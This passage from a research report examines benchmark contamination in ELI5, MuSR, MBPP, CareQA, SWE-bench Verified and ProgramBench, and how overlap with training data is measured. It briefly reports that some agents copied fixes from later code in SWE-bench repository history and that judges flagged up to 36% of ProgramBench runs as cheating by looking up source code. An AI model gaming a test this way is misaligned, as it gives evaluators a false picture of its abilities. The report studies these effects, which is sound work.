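This filter missed most of the repeats. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) examined the version of ELI5 in KILT, a collection of knowledge tests. For each of 300 validation questions, they used a search model to find the seven most similar training questions. Crowd workers then labelled each pair as roughly the same question, different questions on similar topics, or neither. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one of the seven was a paraphrase, and all 300 had at least one on a similar topic. The 81% is approximate because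 the workers' agreement was only fair (0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An automatic paraphrase detector found matches for only 46% of the same questions, and often missed paraphrases with very different wording.

The paraphrases had little visible effect on the scores for written answers. By the workers' labels, Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 25.0 F1 on questions with a paraphrase in training and 24.5 on the rest, while its ROUGE-L score was half a point lower on questions with a paraphrase. But only 53 questions had no paraphrase, and ROUGE-L is such a poor measure of these answers that it could hide a large effect. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0, higher than one published system. Their own system outscored the longest human answers, 24.4 to 21.2, although people preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

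KILT also scores whether a system finds the Wikipedia article that supports the answer. Here the difference was much bigger: the top search result was correct for 14.0% of questions with a paraphrase and 5.3% of those without one. But the answers were about as good when the researchers replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones. The model still wrote knowledgeably about using Faraday cages to protect electronics, which surprised the researchers because they had pretrained it only on books published before 1919. They think a major reason is that the model had already learned much of what it needed from ELI5's training questions.

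They recommend finding paraphrases automatically and having people check them, or holding out whole topics, such as sport. These remedies address different problems. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents exploit planted shortcuts, distinguishes near-duplicates across a split from samples that share a common source. Removing paraphrases from ELI5 would fix the near-duplicates, but every remaining question would still come from the same forum.

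Researchers still use ELI5. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) samples 10,444 of its questions for training and 1,056 for testing. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) removes duplicates of the test questions from ELI5's training and development sets, but any reworded duplicates that the check misses remain. Neither the split nor the deduplication changes the pretraining data. A corpus built with the DCLM filter, which was trained on popular ELI5 posts, may well contain many ELI5 threads.

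### Fine-tuning on duplicates of half a benchmark

ELI5 can't show how a model would have scored if it had never trained on the related questions. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. They split a benchmark in half and fine-tuned the model on duplicates of one half (the seen items). They then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark meant to measure a related skill. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the gain shallow generalisation.

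They used three benchmarks:

- MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories with two suspects, which a program and a language model generate from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. The control was True Detective, another set of mysteries.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. The control was the school science test ARC Challenge.
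- For the Python exercises in MBPP, the control was HumanEval, another programming test.

To make semantic duplicates for MuSR, the researchers had GPT-4 write a new story from the same facts, or from a version in which they had changed facts that didn't affect the solution. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote new solutions, and the researchers ran the solutions to check them. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and substituted categories, such as shapes for colours, in various combinations. Exact duplicates repeated the original items. Opus 4.5 also wrote step-by-step reasoning for the fine-tuning examples.

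The table gives accuracy in percent for the main versions.

| Test | Fine-tuning examples | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same facts, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Several facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar text, no duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
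| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar text, no duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, shuffled and substituted | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar text, no duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |

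#### MuSR

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on MuSR by 20 to 22 points, with about the same gain on the unseen half as on the seen half. Memory of particular stories therefore explains almost none of the gain. For the unseen mysteries, duplicates of the seen ones are only examples of the same kind of problem, so the model must have learned something about how to solve them. Palavalli and colleagues found much the same on SQuAD, where training on other items gave nearly all the benefit of training on the test items.

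Part of what the model learned was the reasoning of a stronger model, Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of these mysteries. The fine-tuned model scored 86% to 87% after training on Opus's reasoning, but 81% to 83% after the same amount of training on reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%. Web pages that restate a test problem seldom include such careful worked solutions.

The score on True Detective, the control, hardly moved, but Olmo 3 was already close to the 24% or so expected from guessing. It could have become somewhat better at mysteries in general without solving enough of these harder ones to raise its score. Scores on six other tests, including BoolQ, HellaSwag and PIQA, also changed by no more than 1.4 points. These results show that the training did no general harm, but they provide little evidence about the model's ability to solve mysteries because the tests measure quite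 different skills.

Spiesberger and colleagues saw no gain from merely similar text, which they take as evidence that topic alone isn't enough. This comparison is weak for MuSR, because even the most similar text in the part of Olmo 3's training data that they searched was nothing like a MuSR problem.

#### MBPP and ZebraLogic

The similar-text comparison is more informative on MBPP because Olmo 3's training data contains many Python exercises. Similar exercises that were not duplicates raised accuracy by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error, while semantic duplicates raised it by 7.2 points on the unseen half. Exact duplicates mostly helped with the seen items. A model may learn more about programming from several different solutions to a problem than from the same solution repeated.

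The 7.2-point gain is itself uncertain. Each of the two scores has a standard error of 3.4 points, so if one treats them as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(3.4² + 3.4²) ≈ 4.8

The gain on unseen MBPP items is only 1.5 times its standard error, though a paired comparison of the same items would probably be more precise. The 11.7-point gain on HumanEval, the control, is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the evidence that the training helped is stronger there than on unseen MBPP items. Shallow generalisation would produce the opposite pattern. The new solutions had a comment explaining each line of code, which may have helped the model with Python more broadly.

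Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that so many changes made the training puzzles and their accompanying reasoning too different from the real test. Exact duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 6.5 points, but Olmo 3's developers had accidentally trained it on about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" items were not new to it.

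### A test at an estimated natural rate

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates is far more concentrated exposure than a model would get from ordinary training data. The researchers therefore estimated how often duplicates occur in Olmo 3's data. Among the 0.1% of training examples most similar to a given MBPP item, about 40% were duplicates of it, according to a language model that labelled a sample. That gives

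0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000 training examples

They then applied this rate to MuSR. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 seen mysteries. A second version of the data had four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a clean version had neither. They fine-tuned three base models (models that had only been pretrained) on each version for 10 passes. The table shows accuracy on the unseen mysteries.

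| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Semantic lead over clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

All three leads are statistically significant. With exact duplicates in their training data, Alibaba's two Qwen models answered 99% and 100% of the seen mysteries correctly and also outperformed the clean versions on unseen ones. Memorising the seen mysteries evidently didn't stop the models from learning something that also helped on new ones.

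The result for Olmo 3 is the least secure. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% on the unseen items and the contaminated one 56.5%. By the tenth pass, the contaminated model had gained 5.9 points and the clean one had lost 6.4, leaving a gap of 11.4 points. More than half of that gap came from the clean model getting worse. The contaminated model's lead would be 5.0 points if measured against the clean model's score at five passes. The Qwen results are more convincing because the clean models improved with training and the contaminated ones were ahead after five passes.

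Guessing between two suspects gives 50% accuracy, so Olmo 3 and Qwen3 began at about chance. Some of the gain may come from learning how to approach a task they could not do at all before, and a model that already solves most such mysteries would have less room to improve.

The experiment was also only partly "natural". The rate comes from simple Python exercises, which people post constantly, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Matching that rate for each item meant that murder mysteries made up 5% of the data (125 × 0.0004 = 0.05), and the model saw each one 10 times. The duplicates were synthetic and close to the test's format, whereas real ones are often fragments, or solutions in another programming language. The researchers added them during fine-tuning, so the same material spread through trillions of tokens of pretraining could have a larger or smaller effect.

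### A medical exam outside the leaked data

The *Gaperon* team trained on complete test sets, which should be the clearest way to produce gains that don't spread. Two versions of their 8-billion-parameter model, Pepper and Garlic, had the same training until the last 100 billion tokens. Pepper then received ordinary data along with the training parts of more than 40 benchmarks. Garlic also received the test parts, in much higher proportions. The team tried several mixes and tested the models on four benchmarks they had left out of the leaked collection.

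| Benchmark left out | Pepper | Garlic, 8% benchmark data | Garlic, 16% | Garlic, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareQA | 39.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| ANLI R1 (logical inference) | 40.5 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Scores on CareQA rose by up to 16.9 points, while most of the other changes were small. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) describes the test, which has 5,621 four-option questions from Spain's 2020 to 2024 exams for specialist health training. GPT-4 translated the questions into English. An older test, HeadQA, uses the same exams from 2013 to 2017. The two tests have no questions in common, but if the leaked collection included HeadQA, Garlic had trained on questions from earlier years of the same exams.

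The model might have learned medical facts from other leaked tests, since MMLU has questions on subjects such as anatomy. It might also just have become better at choosing among options. Scores on the leaked tests somewhat support the second explanation. Without worked examples in the prompt, Garlic beat Pepper by 30 points on CommonsenseQA and 19 on MMLU, both multiple-choice tests, but by only 3 on HellaSwag, where the model rates possible continuations of a text. Memorizing the leaked answers could have raised all three scores. The pattern doesn't hold for PIQA, which the team also classes as multiple-choice, because scores there didn't improve at all.

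A separate experiment also suggests that gains may come from learning the format of the questions. *Medical Data Anneal*, an undated report, found that training a model on medical multiple-choice questions made it better at predicting held-out text from the same question sets, but not much better at predicting abstracts and articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. The report suggests that the training may have steered the model towards the style of exam questions, or that the questions contained little useful medical knowledge.

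EuroLLM-9B, a model of similar size whose developers did not take part in the leak experiment, scored 51.9% on CareQA. So a model of this kind could plausibly reach Garlic's 56.3%, and Pepper's 39.4% may understate its medical knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something similar on MMLU, where older models improved greatly after training on multiple-choice questions from other tests.

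### When is a gain shallow?

The CareQA gain is not shallow by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, because CareQA was outside the training data. But a gain on a control benchmark can come from a skill that only tests require. If Garlic mainly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, it is no more useful to a doctor who asks a question without listing four possible answers.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that a fine-tuned model gains M points from remembering particular items, B from a skill that works only on that benchmark, and G from a skill that works more widely. Then, in the simplest case,

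gain on seen items = M + B + G
gain on unseen items = B + G
gain on the control = G

For the MuSR duplicates with several changed facts, the three gains are 21.5, 21.9 and 1.5 points. M is therefore about zero, B is 20.4 and G is 1.5, so the gain looks like almost pure shallow generalisation. For MBPP's semantic duplicates, the gains are 8.7, 7.2 and 11.7, so B is −4.5. A negative B is hard to interpret, but it probably means that the control and the benchmark measure G on different scales. HumanEval may overstate G, while True Detective may understate it, especially for a model that scores close to chance.

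Choosing a better control is hard. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether AI agents improve with experience of business tasks, notes that an agent may improve merely by reusing a template if the training tasks directly demonstrate the procedure the test requires. But if the training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads rules across the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test tasks. By this standard, ARC Challenge is a poor control for ZebraLogic, since practice on logic grids wouldn't be expected to teach school science.

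Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) describe a clearer case of learning in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* They trained two versions of a small language model on the same question-answering data, and gave one of them extra synthetic exercises in simple numerical reasoning. Some were short passages about football scores. Others were formulas with made-up words, including one where the model had to pick which of two nonsense names went with the smaller number.

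They then looked only at test items that the model was very unlikely to have memorised. For each test item and training example, they calculated

similarity = 100 × (similarity of the questions + similarity of the answers) / 2

where a language model's numerical representations of the texts supplied the two similarities. They kept an item if its closest training example scored below 60 and shared no answer words with it. On these items, the extra exercises improved results by 9.0% on DROP and 25.7% on ROPES, a test of reasoning about cause and effect in passages from Wikipedia and science textbooks. Tests that did not call for this kind of reasoning showed no significant change. Because both versions of the model had the same pretraining and answered the same items, anything they had read beforehand is unlikely to explain the difference.

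The football exercises resemble DROP, which has many questions about football games, so a sceptic could call the gain on DROP shallow. The gain on ROPES is better evidence, although only 197 of its items passed the filter. The researchers had also predicted which tests would benefit from the kind of reasoning the exercises taught, which makes the gain stronger evidence of learning than if they had explained it only after seeing the results.

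Spiesberger and colleagues have less evidence about what their model learned. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that changes a model through a small number of added parameters, and they acknowledge that this might push the model towards templates instead of general reasoning. They reply that any such limit applied equally to all their training conditions. That answers the concern for the comparison between duplicates and other text, but not for the comparison between the unseen half and the control. A method that can teach templates and little else would raise scores on the unseen half and leave the control flat, whatever a longer training run might have achieved.

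They claim that some benchmark gains are narrower than they look, not that the gains are illusory. Whether that matters depends on what the score is used to show. Someone who wants short Python functions can reasonably treat the MBPP result as a real improvement. A developer who cites a higher MuSR score as evidence of better general reasoning needs to show improvement on something other than MuSR.

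### What this implies for source text

In all of these fine-tuning experiments, the training data contained versions of the task, usually with worked answers. None of them tested source text alone, so they don't contradict the small gains from training on SQuAD passages without the questions. The MBPP result suggests that text on the right subject does little unless it poses or solves the same problem, so an article on steam engines would probably do little for a question about the Rankine cycle.

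The experiments apply more directly where the source text consists of tasks with answers, as on forums, exam sites and programming exercise sites. Training on other threads from such a site may raise the score on a test item even if the corpus lacks the thread behind it. One of those threads may ask the same question, or the model may learn from thousands of them what a good answer looks like.

The usual comparison between flagged and clean items would also miss this effect. If a researcher flagged exactly the seen half of MuSR, the model trained on new stories from the same facts would score 85.8% on the flagged items and 86.2% on the clean ones. Overlap would appear to have had no effect, even though fine-tuning had raised the clean score by 20.2 points. In the earlier notation, Δ would be close to zero because training had reduced L_unread as well as L_read.

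Small gaps between flagged and clean items, like those in the GPT-3 paper, are therefore weaker evidence when a test is made from forum threads than when it is made from encyclopedia articles. An adequate comparison for ELI5 would need one model that had read the test threads and another that hadn't read any of the forum or copies of its questions on other sites.

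## Tests cut from code repositories

Like the forum threads behind ELI5, the public records of a software project contain both questions and answers, because programmers use them to report faults, discuss them and post the corrected code. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark made from such records, tests whether models can repair real programs. The projects continued after each repair, so a model's training data may include a later version of the code it has to fix.

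### From a bug report to a test item

A repository holds the current and earlier versions of a project's code. On GitHub, a site that hosts public repositories, users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

SWE-bench's creators collected merged pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects in 2023. As Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain, they kept only those that had a matching issue and also changed the project's own tests. That left 2,294 tasks, each with four parts:

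- the repository as it stood just before the fix
- the text of the issue
- the gold patch, which is the change that a programmer actually made
- the tests, some of which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, while others pass on both and so detect new damage

A model receives the old repository and the issue, but never the gold patch or the tests. It solves the task only if its change passes every test. Most models work as agents, running commands, opening files and revising their work over many steps.

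A fix can be as short as two lines, as in Django task 11451. According to the issue, Django's login code queries the database even when the username is missing. The gold patch makes the method stop early if there is no username or no password.

Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them. Three engineers judged each task separately, looking for vague issues and tests that would reject a correct fix. The 500 tasks kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half of them come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. The fixes they expected to take under 15 minutes changed five lines on average.

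### Training data from the project's future

The answer to a test cut from a repository is a change to the code, so any copy of Django made after the maintainers merged the login fix includes the two new lines. Release notes may also describe the change in words, and the discussion under an issue often explains how to make it. The Wikipedia paragraph behind a SQuAD question, by contrast, changes little from year to year and doesn't mark the answer.

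A SWE-bench item is closer to HellaSwag's WikiHow items than to SQuAD, because its reference answer is source text that the prompt leaves out. Source overlap also varies in degree. A copy of the repository from before the fix gives a model only background, while a later copy contains the repaired code. The pull request and its linked issue together contain the problem, the gold patch and the new tests, so their presence in the corpus amounts to item contamination even if SWE-bench's own files never entered it.

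Solutions also leak in two ways that don't involve pretraining. John Yang, one of SWE-bench's creators, says in Snorkel AI's interview *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that some agents copied the fix from later versions of the code left in the repository's history. In other cases, the issue contains the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 model-written patches, in which 32.67% of the issues included the complete solution. Brand and Denain don't count this as a flaw, because real bug reports often suggest fixes.

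### OpenAI's audit of Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, when it published the audit that found the Django release notes. The audit began with 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a Python code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't mention. One pull request for the algebra package SymPy resolved three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

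GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, the earlier example, which requires a parameter (`edit_only`) that the task doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 also wrote in its reasoning that the code it was given might be older than the parameter, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

This is how underspecified tests reward prior exposure. Suppose that a model can write a correct fix with probability c, and that m different designs would satisfy the issue equally well, but the tests accept only one of them. Its chance of passing is then

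- c/m if it picks a design at random
- c if it remembers the design that the project chose

With c = 0.9 and m = 5, the chances are 18% and 90%. If the tests accept any correct fix, this advantage disappears, although remembering the gold patch might still raise c.

The faulty tasks matter most when models have solved nearly everything else. If no model could pass the 82 without inside knowledge, an unexposed model could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The top score in June 2026 was 95.0%, or 475 tasks (Digital Applied, 2026). Even if all 25 failures were among the 82, that model passed 57 of them. It need not have remembered all 57. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a good programmer could guess some of the names, perhaps including `get_annotation`, that a model trained on the later code would already have seen.

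### What the models remembered

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task, for 15 turns each. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the gold patch and the tests, and GPT-5 varied its prompts to draw out details. One judge model rated how much new information appeared, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced a gold patch or specific details of the task for some items. These examples show that exposure happened, but OpenAI did not publish how many it found.

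They also prove different things. The table includes the `edit_only` case and gives the least exposure that would explain each example.

| What the model produced | What it had to go on | Least exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: the `edit_only` parameter | The issue and the old repository | Django's release notes |
| Claude Opus 4.5: a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy package Astropy | The task's identifier and a description of the change | An old copy of the file |
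| GPT-5.2: the two lines added to Django's login code | The identifier and part of the issue's title | A later copy of Django |
| Gemini 3 Flash: a Django issue, its fix and the line numbers | The identifier alone | A document linking the identifier to the issue and the fix |

The lines Claude reproduced word for word show only source overlap, because the gold patch deleted them and any copy of Astropy from before the fix contains them. Only Gemini's answer requires item contamination to explain it. Even that answer may not have come from a copy of SWE-bench, because each task's identifier includes the number of the original pull request.

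*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) estimated how common such memories are. The researchers gave models each issue a piece at a time, without the repository, and had human experts check the output for correct details missing from the prompt. Every model showed such recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks. This includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it could have learned from training on the project's code. Models recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18% of tasks, which is better evidence that they had been trained on the fix.

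### Naming the file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this kind of recall. They gave each model a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, o3, was right on 76% of Verified tasks.

For comparison, the researchers used other SWE-bench tasks, mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, issues from seven other popular Python projects (including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch), and issues from C# projects. The table averages the ten models' scores. The last column leaves out issues that mention the file's path or an import statement.

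| Source of the issues | Number | Correct file, % | Without path clues, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| C# projects | 75 | 25.1 | 12.1 |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score for any model on the other Python projects, but its chart shows 56%.)

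Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular tasks and also know SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well. The averages support the first claim better than the second. If the models knew those projects unusually well, they should have done better on new issues from them than on issues from NumPy or pandas, but they didn't. Accuracy fell by 17 points when the issues were newer but hardly changed when the project was different.

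The comparison does not show how a model would perform on a project absent from its training data. NumPy and pandas are as public as Django, and naming a path without a list of files takes some knowledge of the project. Liang and colleagues print an issue about the scikit-learn class `RidgeClassifierCV`. Someone who knows that library's layout would look among its linear models, even without having seen the issue. Such familiarity probably explains much of the 50% on newer issues.

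The 17-point drop could also have causes other than memory of the tasks. Projects move their files, so a model that learned an older layout may name a path that no longer exists. Bugs that turn up late in a project's life may be harder to trace. The reviewers of Verified kept clearly written issues, which should make the tasks easier, but models did only 3.5 points worse on the rest of SWE-bench. Some of the tasks may need little searching. In *RepoMirage* (2026), GPT-5 opened a single file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88.0%. Either the issues point clearly to the right place, or the model had already learned the location in training.

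The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by the difficulty of the issues. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes, gave eight models the rest of the file along with the issue and the functions' names, and asked them to write the missing code. They then measured the share of five-token runs in the output that matched the repaired code. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, and 13.9% on the other Python projects. On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code that was closer to the faulty version than to the repaired one, as would be expected if they had been trained on the faulty version but not the repaired one. The differences are only a few percentage points, though, because the two versions of a function share most of their lines.

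### The same tasks in disguise

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. The researchers found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most similar to the pretraining data and on those least similar to it. Comparing different tasks always leaves some doubt about whether they are equally hard, and here the exercises that appear all over the web may just be the easy ones.

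Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same Verified tasks in both original and altered form. For the altered version, they reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the names in the agent's commands back to the originals so that everything still ran.

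| Model and tasks | Original, % solved | Disguised, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks with the most recall | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Most of the drop in performance came from the new names, and almost none came from rewording the issue. In the two models whose actions the researchers broke down, over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times. This looks more like lost familiarity with the repository than the loss of a memorised answer, although if a model had memorised a gold patch, that patch would also be harder to apply under new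 names.

The disguise may make the tasks harder even for a model that has never seen them, because a name like `LedgerSuite` is misleading for a set of database queries. Chen and colleagues respond that the disguise made no difference on the 110 newer tasks. That is reassuring but not decisive, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of those tasks without the disguise. On Verified, it lost about a quarter of its successes when the tasks were disguised. A similar loss on the newer tasks would be fewer than five, which chance could easily hide.

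The original score is the relevant one for someone who wants help with Django, because the model's knowledge of Django will help with that work. A company whose code is private would learn more from the disguised score.

### ProgramBench and the limits of recall

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether having read a program is enough for a model to reproduce it. It uses 200 programs from public GitHub repositories, ranging from small command-line tools to famous software such as the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. An agent gets the finished program, which it can run but whose code it cannot read, and the documentation. It has no internet access and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program, compare the copy with the original. The researchers also erased each project's history because they had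 seen agents copy later fixes in SWE-bench, a loophole that lasted until October 2025.

At launch in May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. A week later, GPT-5.5 completed one program, a terminal animation called cmatrix. Yang told Snorkel AI that the model had written its version entirely in Python, unlike the original.

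The successful code did not look like recitation either. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. When the researchers banned the original programming language, which should make copying from memory harder, the two Claude Opus models did worse, but the three GPT models improved by 4.2% each and the other four barely changed. In a separate trial with internet access, judges flagged up to 36% of a model's runs for cheating, mostly for looking up the source code, which agents would have had little reason to do if they could recite it.

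Press (2026), a co-author of both SWE-bench and ProgramBench, argues that public sources do not invalidate such tests, because models that had memorised the answers would not have started with scores near 0%. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks, makes a related point using the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A". Similarly, a model that has read a program's code may be unable to reconstruct the code from the program's behaviour.

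This is good evidence against wholesale recitation, but it says little about small fixes. Suppose that a model remembers each line of code correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the other lines. It would then reproduce

- a 5-line fix with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%
- a 1,000-line program with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000

The median original program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines. A model's copy doesn't have to match it line by line, but the copy fails if it misses one test among hundreds, so a model could remember much of the original and still score zero. Low scores when a benchmark is released also don't rule out memorisation by later models. Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before each fix in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to continue it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 12.1% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus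 did so on 31.6%.

Systems can fail a task even when its fix is short and was in the training data. *BenchChecker* (2026) examines 30 Verified tasks whose patches it classes as seen but which the top ten systems consistently failed. In 16 of them, the systems did not find the code that needed changing.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of training on particular code. For each of four open models, they compared a version trained on a set of functions with a similar version from before that training. They gave both versions a function's opening line and the code above it, then ran the results on about ten inputs. They chose functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, which a model would be unlikely to reinvent. Depending on the model and the data, only the trained version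 reproduced the behaviour of 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions in different wording. Another 0.3% to 1.0% came back almost word for word. These rates may be too low, because some of the earlier versions had already seen part of the code.

A model therefore seems unable to reproduce most of the code it was trained on when prompted. The exceptions tended to be functions with many semantic duplicates in the training data. A model is much more likely to reproduce Django's login code, which appears in many releases and in every copy of the project, than a function that somebody posted once.

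## Can overlap be measured well enough to correct a score?

If a fraction r of a test's items have their source text in the pretraining corpus, and having read that text raises a model's score on those items by Δ points on average, the overall score is r × Δ points higher than it would be on unfamiliar text. Anyone who knew both numbers could correct the score by subtracting r × Δ. Researchers have several ways to estimate r, each of which detects overlap with a different part of a test item. Δ is harder to estimate because it depends on how the same model would have scored without having read the text.

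### Matching runs of words

Most developers check for n-gram overlap, but they don't agree on what counts as a match. Li (2023) compares several rules in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*. GPT-3's developers usually flagged an item if it shared a single run of up to 13 words with the corpus. The developers of PaLM, a Google model, flagged an item only if the corpus contained at least 70% of its 8-word runs.

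Under either rule, the longest layer of the item determines the result. For example, a SQuAD item with a 120-word passage and a 10-word question contains 123 runs of eight words, and 113 of them (92%) lie entirely within the passage. Either rule flags the item if the passage is in the corpus, whether or not the question is.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked up the decontamination methods that developers had disclosed for nine models. Run lengths ranged from 10 to 20, and every named method compares wording. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check for meaning, and it gives no details.

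### Searching a whole corpus

Scanning trillions of words for every test item would take too long, so researchers build an index first. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed type of index that is common in genetics. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text and can count within seconds how often any string occurs. The published version covers 83 terabytes of web text.

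They cut each test entry into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

η = strings that occur in the corpus / all strings

An entry is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between. For most tests they searched for the question, but their stated rule for reading tests was to search for the passage.

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page, gives the share of dirty entries for 24 tests. The table shows the figures for a sample of 1,000 SQuAD items. Common Crawl publishes regular snapshots of the web, and the last number in each snapshot's label is the week of the year.

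| Corpus | Dirty SQuAD entries, % |
|---|---|
| The Pile (training part) | 2.8 |
| DCLM-baseline | 40.1 |
| Common Crawl 2025-05 | 2.7 |
| Common Crawl 2025-08 | 33.0 |
| Common Crawl 2025-13 | 10.1 |
| Common Crawl 2025-18 | 1.5 |
| Common Crawl 2025-21 | 2.0 |
| Common Crawl 2025-26 | 8.5 |

DCLM-baseline draws on a decade of crawls and its filter favours test-like pages, so a high figure is to be expected there. The jumps between snapshots are surprising because, with 1,000 items, random sampling would move these figures by only a point or two.

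A few copied files could explain SQuAD's jumps. The share of dirty entries in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, went from 0.7% in the 2025-18 snapshot to 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches in an earlier snapshot to one online dataset made from GSM8K. If SQuAD's jumps have a similar cause, they reflect item contamination rather than the spread of Wikipedia articles.

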